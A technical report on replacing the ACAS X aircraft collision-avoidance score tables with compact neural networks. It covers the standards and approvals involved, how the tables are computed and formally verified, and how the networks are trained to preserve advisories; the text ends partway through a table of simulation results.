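# Certifying Neural Networks That Replace Lookup Tables in Aircraft Collision Avoidance

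## The collision-avoidance table and the proposal to replace it

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes dangerously close, issues an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Large airliners carry one called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS II with a very large table of scores. The equipment looks up the current encounter and issues the instruction with the best score. The version that turns uncrewed aircraft left or right has a table too big for the computers that aircraft normally carry. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed training a neural network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space.

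Replacing the table with a neural network addresses the memory problem but creates a certification problem. The network only approximates the table, so in some encounters it returns a different instruction. A manufacturer has to show an aviation authority that those differences are harmless or that something else catches them. No manufacturer is known to have done so, and as of mid-2026 the public civil record shows no approved ACAS X equipment that uses a neural network. The work so far consists of a decade of research and a set of proposed certification arguments.

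### From TCAS II to ACAS X

Work on collision avoidance sped up after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but the United States made TCAS compulsory for airlines only in 1987, a year after a light aircraft hit a DC-9 over Cerritos, California. TCAS sends out a radio interrogation once a second. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude, and TCAS uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed. According to the trade publication The Air Current, fixed rules dating from the 1980s then determine whether there is a hazard, whether to climb or descend, and how fast. A traffic advisory only directs the crew's attention to the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction that pilots must follow, and in TCAS II it is always vertical. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that the aircraft do not manoeuvre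 into each other. From here on, "advisory" means the instruction the system gives at each step, including "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre.

The risk of a midair collision has fallen by 90% since the mandate, partly because of TCAS. But according to FAA figures cited by The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with an instruction to climb and 70% with one to descend, probably in part because some alerts are needless. The old rules also suit only aircraft that fly predictably and can climb on demand, which excludes many helicopters and drones.

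ACAS X changes the decision logic and adds better tracking data, notably the positions that aircraft determine by satellite navigation and broadcast over ADS-B. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold and assigned penalties to needless alerts and to near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within set horizontal and vertical distances. A computer on the ground then calculated a score for every advisory in every modelled situation, and the aircraft carries these scores as the reference table. The Air Current reports that, for aeroplanes, ACAS X gives 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision than TCAS.

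ACAS X has several versions. ACAS Xa is for crewed aeroplanes, directly replaces TCAS II and issues only vertical advisories. Xo extends it to special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft and can order turns as well as climbs and descents. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) also lists sXu for small drones, Xr for rotorcraft and Xp, a passive version for smaller aircraft that only receives ADS-B broadcasts. Most of the neural-network research started from Xu's horizontal logic.

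### Who approves the equipment, and what they have approved

The most important authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They approve equipment and its installation but rely on industry bodies to write most of the technical standards. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish matching performance standards: DO-385 and ED-256 for Xa and Xo, and DO-386 and ED-275 for Xu. The FAA then invokes a standard in a technical standard order, which sets the minimum that a manufacturer's equipment must meet. For the rotorcraft version, for example, an RTCA committee, SC-147, writes the standard, and the FAA plans a new order and new advisory circulars to bring it into force, according to RTCA's *December 2025 PMC Report* (2025).

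RTCA also publishes DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. None of these documents was written for trained networks, so a third body, SAE, is now involved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study of networks backed up by stored table entries, describes a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group whose forthcoming standard, AS6983, covers machine learning.

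The FAA's order for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS X to the international rules from November 2022. A 2025 European Union regulation lets large turbine aeroplanes carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but it does not cover uncrewed aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), only Xa and Xo were approved for European airspace.

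*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reported "No certifications granted or applied" after three and a half years of the Xa order. In spring 2026 The Air Current found that the FAA had still certified no commercial version. That June, AIN reported that Europe had allowed Xa but that nobody had deployed it. The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it planned to certify Xu equipment in 2027 and Xr around 2029. It expected Xa in service only between 2035 and 2040, because the American requirement applies only to aeroplanes with an entirely new type certificate. Congress may shorten that wait. After a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, US accident investigators recommended ACAS X for every aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

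Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* contradicts this account. It says that the system has been "operational on commercial aircraft for years" and that onboard versions compress the table with deep neural networks, but it names no product, manufacturer or airline. The approvals Bianco cites are real, but they apply to the standard. They allow companies to build and certify equipment, and reporting in AIN and The Air Current indicates that no company has finished doing so for the airline market. An Xa unit would also have little need for a network, since Julian and colleagues report that block compression, a simpler method, was adequate for the vertical tables. Loose terminology may have contributed to the confusion. The Air Current, for example, describes the onboard databases as products of machine learning, but a planning algorithm computed the scores from a model, without learning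 from recorded examples.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) calls the Xu tables certified. However, the FAA did not release the orders that make Xu certification possible until March 2026, and the first certification that ACSS has announced is still only planned. "Reference table" is a better term because it implies only that a network has to match the table, whatever the table's legal status.

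### How the horizontal logic picks an advisory

The horizontal Xu logic describes an encounter with seven numbers. Five describe the geometry and speeds as seen from above, one accounts for the vertical dimension, and one records the system's previous advice so that the system does not switch between left and right without good reason. A table can hold only finitely many situations, so each variable takes a limited set of values. The right-hand column gives the number of values for each variable in the tables used by Boniol and colleagues.

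| State variable | Meaning | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from own aircraft to the intruder | 41 |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| v_own | Speed of own aircraft | 12 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | 5 |

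The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second, so a strong left held for 30 seconds turns the aircraft 90 degrees.

In the simplest case, the equipment estimates the seven values from its sensors, finds the nearest grid point, reads the five scores stored there, and picks the highest. Boniol and colleagues describe the entries as costs and pick the lowest, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

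Real sensors are noisy, and the logic allows for that. The tracking software produces several candidate states, each with a weight for how likely it is, and Julian and colleagues give the resulting choice as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the table's score for advisory a in state s, and b is the weight of each candidate state. In an invented example, a state with weight 0.7 gives clear of conflict a score of −1 and strong left −3. A closer, more dangerous state with weight 0.3 gives clear of conflict −20 and strong left −4. The weighted totals are −6.7 for clear of conflict and −3.3 for strong left, so the system orders a turn, although the more likely state alone calls for none.

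The scores are also needed when there are two or more intruders, because the logic scores the advisories against each intruder separately, then either takes the worst case or adds the scores. A replacement that returned only the best advisory would not provide these scores, even if it always picked the right advisory.

### How large the table is

Published figures for the size of the Xu table range from 2 GB to "hundreds of gigabytes" because they measure different things.

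The grid above has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, not counting the previous advisory. Each of the five previous advisories has its own table of this size, and every state needs five scores. At two bytes per score, each table takes about 898 MB, and all five take about 4.5 GB. Boniol and colleagues give 944 MB per table, about 5% more. The difference is small enough that it could come from the file format or the choice of units.

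Julian and colleagues used a coarser grid, with 120 million states (counting the previous advisory as part of the state) against 449 million in the later tables. Their 600 million scores take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each, which matches the "over 2GB" they report. The later tables hold nearly four times as many scores but are about twice as large, apparently because each score is stored in half as many bytes.

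| Published figure | What it refers to | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of gigabytes | Raw output of the optimisation, before thinning | 2.4 GB × 180 ≈ 430 GB |
| Over 2 GB | Thinned table in Julian and colleagues | 120 million × 5 × 4 bytes = 2.4 GB |
| 944 MB per table | Five tables in Boniol and colleagues | 449 million × 5 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.5 GB |
| At least 4 GiB | Memory needed to embed the system, in Christensen and colleagues | 4.5 GB ≈ 4.2 GiB |

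The largest figure is the size of the table the optimisation produces. Engineers then shrank the table by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly. The 4 GiB figure most likely refers to the same tables as the 4.5 GB figure, but in binary units.

Any of these would fit easily in a laptop's memory. Avionics computers have much less memory, and replacing one means certifying new hardware, which is slow and expensive. Christensen and colleagues report that the latest variants of a GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 MB, about a ninth of what the five tables need. For older equipment, Julian and colleagues found no formal limit but judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Even if they had stored each score in only two bytes, their table would have taken 1.2 GB, ten times that target.

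### The neural proposal and its public stand-ins

An algorithm that exploited the table's symmetries could not shrink it enough without hurting performance, and general file compression did not help because the equipment needs the whole table uncompressed in memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore used a neural network to approximate the table, an approach this report calls neural compression. The network takes the state variables as inputs and returns five scores, one per advisory, and the aircraft stores only the network's parameters, which occupy 2.4 MB. Decision trees, the best alternative they found, chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states even when allowed up to 100 MB. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attributed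 the better results to the network smoothing over the jumps between grid points. Later work mostly uses an array of 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and band of τ.

Much of the later research uses HCAS and VCAS instead of the Xu table. These are simplified horizontal and vertical systems modelled on early prototypes of Xu and Xa, and anyone can download their code and tables. HCAS has the same five advisories as Xu. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories, and each network covers a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 states. VCAS uses relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, τ and the previous advisory to choose among nine advisories, which range from "do not climb" to a climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. It has nine networks, each covering about 4.05 million states.

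The public versions are small because they cover a narrower range of conditions. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. It also stops at a range of 56,000 feet, while the Xu standard requires surveillance of head-on traffic out to about 85,000 feet. VCAS limits vertical rates to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with a design maximum of 10,000. For a single value of τ and a single previous advisory, the Xu tables described by Boniol and colleagues contain about 9 million states, roughly 167 times as many as HCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full Xu envelope at HCAS's resolution would take 1.2 billion states.

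A verification method that works on HCAS may well work on ACAS Xu too, but its running time, the network's error rate and the memory required have to be measured again on the larger table.

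## How the ACAS X tables were shown to be safe

The safety case for the ACAS X tables is mainly statistical. The designers computed the scores from a probabilistic model, then simulated large numbers of encounters to compare the resulting logic with TCAS II. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also tried to prove individual advisories safe. They found billions of table states in which the advisory failed their safety condition even though a different one would have been safer, and a neural network that copies the table also reproduces these advisories.

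### How the optimisation produces the scores

The model behind the table is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, advisories, the probability of moving from each state to the next under each advisory, and penalties for unwanted events. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the previous advisory has to be a state variable. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that for ACAS X the probabilities describe how likely the two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, carries a large penalty, and issuing an advisory carries a small one.

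Dynamic programming turns this model into scores. The computation starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one time step at a time:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

R is the immediate penalty for giving advisory a in state s, written as a negative number. P is the probability that the next state is s′, and the last term is the best score available from s′.

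In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 100. In state A, the aircraft are one step from passing each other. State B comes one step earlier and leads either to A or to a harmless state worth 0.

| State and advisory | Chance of the bad outcome | Expected future penalty | Advisory penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no advisory | 2% chance of collision | −200 | 0 | −200 |
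| A, climb | 0.5% chance of collision | −50 | −100 | −150 |
| B, no advisory | 30% chance of reaching A | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| B, climb | 10% chance of reaching A | −15 | −100 | −115 |

The best choice in A is to climb, so the computation carries −150 back to B. The best choice in B is to wait, because most encounters that pass through B resolve themselves.

The penalties determine how much risk the table allows. In A, an advisory is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than 100/10,000, or one percentage point. If the advisory penalty were 160, climbing would score −210 and the table would recommend no advisory. That choice would still be optimal for those penalties, even though it makes a collision four times as likely. Designers accept this added risk because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

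In flight, ACAS Xa interpolates between neighbouring grid points instead of reading the nearest one. It then sometimes corrects the result with "online" scores that account for factors outside the model, such as the ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft.

### Simulated encounters and risk ratios

A table that is optimal for one model may perform badly in real traffic. To find out, engineers use encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft approach each other, built from recorded radar tracks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published one in 2008 for cooperative aircraft, meaning those with working transponders. A simulator draws an encounter from the model and runs it twice, once with the collision avoidance system and once without. Over many encounters, this gives the risk ratio:

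$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

Suppose that a million simulated encounters produce 1,000 near mid-air collisions without any system and 100 with TCAS II, a risk ratio of 0.10. If ACAS X lowers collision risk by a further 20%, as The Air Current reports, the count falls to 80 and the ratio to 0.08. A difference of 20 events could easily be due to chance, so such comparisons need very large simulations. The reported drop in nuisance alerts is easier to measure because alerts are much more common than collisions. Maggard lists both improvements for the FAA but gives no numbers.

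A risk ratio also combines results from all encounters, so a low ratio doesn't rule out harmful advisories. Some of those 80 near mid-air collisions might happen in encounters that would have ended safely if the system had issued no advisory, and the ratio would still be 0.08.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) simulated the 2025 collision near Washington and found that ACAS Xa's alerts improved on those of TCAS II (*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026). The regional jet's TCAS had worked as designed but issued no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. TCAS II suppresses all such advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground in a climb and 900 feet in a descent. The NTSB concluded that ACAS Xa could use lower limits. These altitude limits can decide the outcome of an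 encounter however good the scores are.

Evidence about the quality of the advisories comes from simulation, because nobody could stage enough real encounters to estimate a risk ratio. Flight tests have the narrower purpose of showing that the system works properly in the aircraft. For a manufacturer's first installation of TCAS II, the FAA's advisory circular *AC 20-151C* (2017) generally calls for ground tests, basic flight tests and planned encounters with another equipped aircraft.

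### What the standards supply and what a manufacturer tests

The performance standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385, has two volumes. According to GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, the first sets minimum performance and describes bench tests, including tests specific to the collision avoidance logic. The second describes the algorithms, some required and some only suggested. The European equivalent, EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (ED-256, 2018), also comes with "supplementary material", but it is unclear from the catalogue entry whether that includes the numeric tables.

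The standard has changed since its publication. In September 2022, EASA asked for a revision that European rules could cite as a clean text, according to minutes from RTCA (2023). The revision, ED-256A, appeared in June 2023. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023) explains that it includes earlier corrections, as well as changes from the first implementations and the work on other ACAS X versions. If a later edition changed the scores in the tables, a network trained on an earlier one would need retraining and new evidence.

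DO-386 and ED-275 serve the same purpose for Xu. SAE's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) specifies how the equipment for both versions exchanges data with the rest of the aircraft.

According to the TCAS II circular, the algorithms that coordinate two equipped aircraft when they meet are designed on the assumption that both units contain exactly the same collision avoidance logic. Regulators therefore want every manufacturer to use the same logic, and the TCAS II standard specifies it down to pseudocode. The FAA and its contractors did the software assurance work for the detailed requirements and the pseudocode. Each manufacturer has to show that its own code implements them correctly, and is also responsible for the surveillance software and the interfaces.

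If approvals of ACAS X follow this pattern, a manufacturer that installs the standard tables can rely on evidence others have already produced. A manufacturer that substitutes a network would have to supply its own evidence and also show that two aircraft still coordinate safely when their units sometimes score the advisories differently.

ACAS X also has to be tested differently from TCAS II. The standard test suite for TCAS II exercises every column of every transition table in the specification. The FAA describes this as more than full decision coverage, which roughly means taking every branch in the logic each way. In ACAS X, most of the important decisions come from interpolating between stored numbers, so tests could execute every branch of the code but use only a tiny part of the table. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call conventional coverage testing "hopelessly insufficient".

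### The required software level

ACAS Xa software that generates resolution advisories has to meet Level B of DO-178C, the second most demanding level. Maggard explains that this is because an incorrect or missing resolution advisory counts as a hazardous failure, one category below catastrophic. A false advisory counts as major. The FAA took these categories from its TCAS II circular, which it had tightened after accidents. In one of them, a 2006 collision over Brazil, one crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not operating.

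Under the circular, the probability that TCAS II fails to give a needed advisory, without warning the crew that it can't, should also be at most 1 in 10,000 per flight hour near airports and 1 in 100,000 en route. Applicants may assume that a threatening aircraft appears once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. With these limits and rates, undetected failures could suppress about one needed advisory in 1,000 near airports and one in 500 en route. The hourly limits are lenient for a hazardous failure, which is usually limited to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The FAA accepts them because pilots can also look out for traffic and controllers separate aircraft, but it does not accept those protections as a reason to classify the failure as minor.

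These limits apply to equipment failures, not to how often working equipment gives a poor advisory while correctly following its table. A network's approximation errors do not fit neatly into either group, because the advisory differs from the one the standard logic would have given even though the hardware has not failed and the code may have no bugs.

Neither the circular nor Maggard's presentation classifies the score tables. The tables resemble what DO-178C calls a parameter data item, which is data that influences how software behaves without changing the executable code. The TCAS II circular restricts changes to anything that affects advisories. A manufacturer may not use its minor-change authority to modify software that affects advisories, or any other software in the same partition (a protected part of the system).

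### Proving an advisory safe

Jeannin and colleagues worked under FAA sponsorship as part of the ACAS X development programme. Because the table was too large to verify directly, they first derived a formula for when an advisory is safe, proved it correct with a theorem prover, and then checked the table against it. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory.

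The central concept is a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which an advisory, if the pilot follows it, cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. For example, if the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the least effective compliant response is to accelerate upwards at exactly the required acceleration until the climb rate reaches 1,500 feet per minute, then hold that rate. Any other compliant response leaves the aircraft at the same height or higher. Therefore, if the intruder stays below, ahead of or behind the collision zone along this path, no compliant response can lead to a near mid-air collision.

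For an immediate response, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give the height gained by time t as

$$h_n(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}a\,t^2+v\,t & \text{while } t<(v_{lo}-v)/a\\[4pt] v_{lo}\,t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

where v is the initial vertical speed, v_lo the ordered one and a the acceleration. With r as the initial horizontal distance, r_v as the closing speed and h as the intruder's relative height, all in feet and seconds, the safety condition for a climb is

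$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r-r_v t|>500 \;\;\text{or}\;\; h-h_n(t)<-100$$

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height in level flight, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second. One receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and its pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, during which the gap closes by about 4,450 feet. The collision zone has a radius of 500 feet, so the advisory is safe only if it comes when the aircraft are more than about 4,950 feet apart.

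The researchers proved in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, that no near mid-air collision can occur if every advisory satisfies the condition. They also derived an equivalent formula without the "for all t", so checking each table entry takes only simple arithmetic. Further versions account for a delay before the pilot responds and cover "clear of conflict", which is safe only if some other advisory would still be safe when issued one second later.

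The theorem assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, with no collision avoidance system of its own. It also assumes that the equipped aircraft does not turn and that its pilot always complies, normally within five seconds and with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, the model assumes a response within three seconds at a third of gravity. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

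### Where the table and the theorem disagree

The 2015 comparison covered 648,591,384,375 grid points of "run 13", the development version of ACAS Xa at the time. This is far more than the number of stored scores because the logic uses two smaller tables in succession, with about 700,000 and about 38 million points, and the researchers had to check the combinations.

With a three-second pilot delay, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another advisory could have improved the result. With an immediate response, 2.4% were counterexamples. In both cases, the remaining points include some where no advisory could have guaranteed separation, so they are not all safe.

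The researchers described four counterexamples in detail. Distances in the second column are horizontal unless marked otherwise.

| Advisory | Starting situation | Vertical separation at the near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb, immediate response | Intruder 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft above, closing at 180 ft/s and descending at 3,000 ft/min; own aircraft climbing at 3,000 ft/min | 67 ft |
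| Do not climb, response after 3 seconds | Intruder 650 ft away and 150 ft above, climbing at 500 ft/min; own aircraft climbing at 2,000 ft/min | 82 ft |
| Clear of conflict, then descend one second later | Intruder 150 ft away and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min; own aircraft level | 99.8 ft |
| Clear of conflict, then descend one second later, response after 3 seconds | Intruder 17,500 ft away and 800 ft above, closing at 2,350 ft/s and climbing at 1,500 ft/min; own aircraft climbing at 10,000 ft/min | 11 ft |

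In the first case, the advisory creates the danger. If the pilot had kept climbing, the two aircraft would have crossed in altitude early and passed about 1,000 feet apart. Levelling off instead puts the aircraft in the intruder's path about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them. The last case is less alarming because few encounters would combine the climb rate and closing speed it requires.

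The 2.3% is not the share of real encounters that would go wrong, because grid points are not equally likely to occur and the designers packed them more closely where danger is greater. Many counterexamples are also false alarms. In the 2015 model, the pilot must follow an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often strengthen or reverse it in time. The 2016 paper therefore added regions where an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it, and this more lenient test also found unexpected behaviour.

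The check could also miss problems because it left out noisy sensors, manoeuvring intruders and the online scores, and examined only the grid points. Between grid points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any surrounding point. Run 13 also predates the published standard, so the results do not establish how many counterexamples the current tables contain. The results cover only vertical advisories, but other researchers have since checked properties of the horizontal Xu tables.

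Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X. Designers could penalise unsafe advisories during the optimisation, add the safety condition as another online score, or check the final advisory in flight and replace it if necessary. The third option gives the strongest guarantee when the model's assumptions hold, but it adds a component to the system.

A neural network could therefore match every entry in the table and still give the harmful "do not climb" advisory from the first case. A network that differed from the table there could do better. Exact agreement is still valuable, because if the network always gives the same advisory as the table, the applicant can reuse the statistical evidence for the table. Once the advisories differ, that evidence no longer covers the whole system, and the applicant has to repeat the simulations or show separately that each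 kind of difference is harmless.

### Approvals and equipage in late 2026

No commercial ACAS X equipment had been certified when FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford appeared before a Senate committee in May 2026. He said his agency had worked on the system for a decade but had never signaled to the market to adopt it. He expected a mandate to take about another decade, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026).

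In a February 2026 letter, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA for a mandate that covers both new aircraft and retrofits (NTSB, 2026). It also asked for Xr on all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports once the Xr standard is published.

Congress has moved towards a weaker measure. A House bill, the ALERT Act, would have required the FAA to issue a rule upgrading TCAS-equipped aircraft to ACAS Xa, according to a March summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The NTSB had objected to the ACAS provisions of an earlier version, partly because it feared their level of detail could hinder adoption. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a compromise with the Senate. In *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, Walsh (2026) reports that the compromise would require equipment for receiving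 other aircraft's position broadcasts by the end of 2031. It directs the FAA only to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X. Neither chamber had yet voted on the compromise.

These measures concern crewed aircraft. Recent progress for Xu has been in equipment standards. An FAA order on air-to-air radar that took effect in February 2026 includes a class of radar designed to support Xu, according to the chief executive of the aviation company Reliable Robotics, quoted in Unmanned Airspace.

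## Training a network to reproduce the table

The safety evidence for the table carries over to a network only where both give the same advisory. Training therefore has to preserve both the scores and which advisory scores best. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes one large network trained to reproduce the horizontal Xu table. Two years later, Julian and colleagues replaced that network with 45 small ones.

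These networks turn their inputs into scores through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a set of weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$x_{i+1}=\max(0,\;W_i x_i+b_i)$$

Here x_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i contains the weights, and b_i contains the constants. The output layer omits the last step because scores can be negative. Training starts with random weights and constants, which together are the network's parameters. It then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's scores are from the table's.

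### Why squared error can change the advisory

The usual loss for this kind of problem is squared error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. In many states of the Xu table, the best two scores are close together, so small errors can reverse their order.

In the invented state below, the table's best advisory is weak left. Two networks reproduce three of the five scores exactly and make small errors in the other two.

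| | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Weak left | −5.0 | −5.2 | −4.7 |
| Strong left | −5.9 | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| Weak right | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Strong right | −8.1 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| Advisory chosen | Weak left | Clear of conflict | Weak left |
| Total squared error | | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Total asymmetric loss | | 42.8 | 0.13 |

Training on squared error alone would favour network A, which has the smaller squared error but cancels a turn specified in the table. Network B has a larger squared error but gives the correct advisory.

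Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the advisory. There are two such errors: scoring the best advisory too low and scoring any other advisory too high. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version as a formula. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score, and a* the table's best advisory. The loss for advisory a is then

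$$\ell(s,a)=\begin{cases}c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if } a=a^* \text{ and } e<0\\[3pt] c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if } a\ne a^* \text{ and } e\ge 0\\[3pt] e^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

N is the number of advisories, and Julian and Kochenderfer set c to 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having only one best advisory but N − 1 others. The added |e| matters when errors are small, because the squared error is nearly flat near zero and training on it alone would do little to correct them.

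With five advisories, network A's loss for weak left is 160 × (0.04 + 0.2) = 38.4, and its loss for clear of conflict is 40 × (0.01 + 0.1) = 4.4. Both of network B's errors are in the harmless direction, so its loss is still 0.13 and training now strongly favours it.

On the real table, a network trained with plain squared error kept the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of the states that had them. Training with the asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%.

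The equipment needs all five scores, so a network that learned only to pick the best advisory would not be enough. The asymmetric loss keeps the scores but does little to preserve the order of the lower-ranked advisories. Julian and colleagues found in 2016 that the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, the order of the top two in 23.83%, and the full order in 37.94%. With two intruders, the advisory that ranks second against each of them may be the best overall, so errors lower in the ranking can also change what the aircraft does.

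### Why there are 45 networks

The single network had about 600,000 parameters. The researchers tried between three and seven hidden layers, and six worked best. Training took four days on four graphics processors, with 1,200 passes through the 120 million states. The network's scores had a root mean squared error of 0.923. Linear regression, the simplest alternative, had an error of 17.9, about the same as predicting the average score for every state.

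The large network was too slow. Julian and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer, and computing an advisory took 50 times as long as with the table. The equipment has to evaluate several candidate states for each of up to 30 intruders and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. At 0.6 milliseconds each, 500 evaluations would take 0.3 seconds of the one second between advisories, and an older avionics computer would be much slower.

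The researchers first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights. They removed 2% at a time and retrained the network after each step. By the time they had removed 60%, both the score error and the share of changed advisories had doubled. A pruned network also needs extra bookkeeping, which uses up part of the time saved.

They then divided the table by two of its seven variables: τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of nine τ values and five previous advisories, with the remaining five variables as inputs. Each network is about a fiftieth of the size of the original network, and the equipment evaluates only the one that matches the current τ and previous advisory, so the run time fell to 3% below the table's. Each network takes about two hours to train,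 and four graphics processors can train the whole set in a day.

The 2018 paper describes networks with 45 units in each hidden layer, or about 11,000 parameters. The public networks that most researchers study have six hidden layers of 50 units:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 5 × 50 weights + 50 constants | 300 |
| Connections between the six hidden layers | 5 × (50 × 50 weights + 50 constants) | 12,750 |
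| Last hidden layer to five scores | 50 × 5 weights + 5 constants | 255 |
| Total | | 13,305 |

At four bytes per parameter, one network takes about 53 KB. Together, the 45 networks have 598,725 parameters and take 2.4 MB, the same as the single large network, so using 45 smaller networks saves time but not memory. In the 2018 table, each combination of τ and previous advisory covers about 2.7 million states and 13.3 million scores, so each network has about one parameter for every 1,000 scores it has to reproduce.

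Dividing the table prevents the networks from sharing what they learn about similar encounters at different values of τ, and the equipment needs a rule for values in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the nine values used in the public networks as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. HCAS, the simplified public system, rounds τ down to the nearest value that has a network. A different division might also work better, because Boniol and colleagues found that τ had less influence on the advisory than the other variables when they encoded the tables as decision diagrams.

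### Simulated encounters with the single network

The 2016 study used more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, each weighted by how likely it was to occur. It compared the network with the original table and with "origami" compression, the symmetry-based method that could not shrink the table enough. Origami compression can merge parts of the table that are only roughly alike, and the more it merges, the more advisories change.

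| Version | States where the best advisory changed | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0% | 1.546 | 55.5% |
| Origami, least merging | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% |
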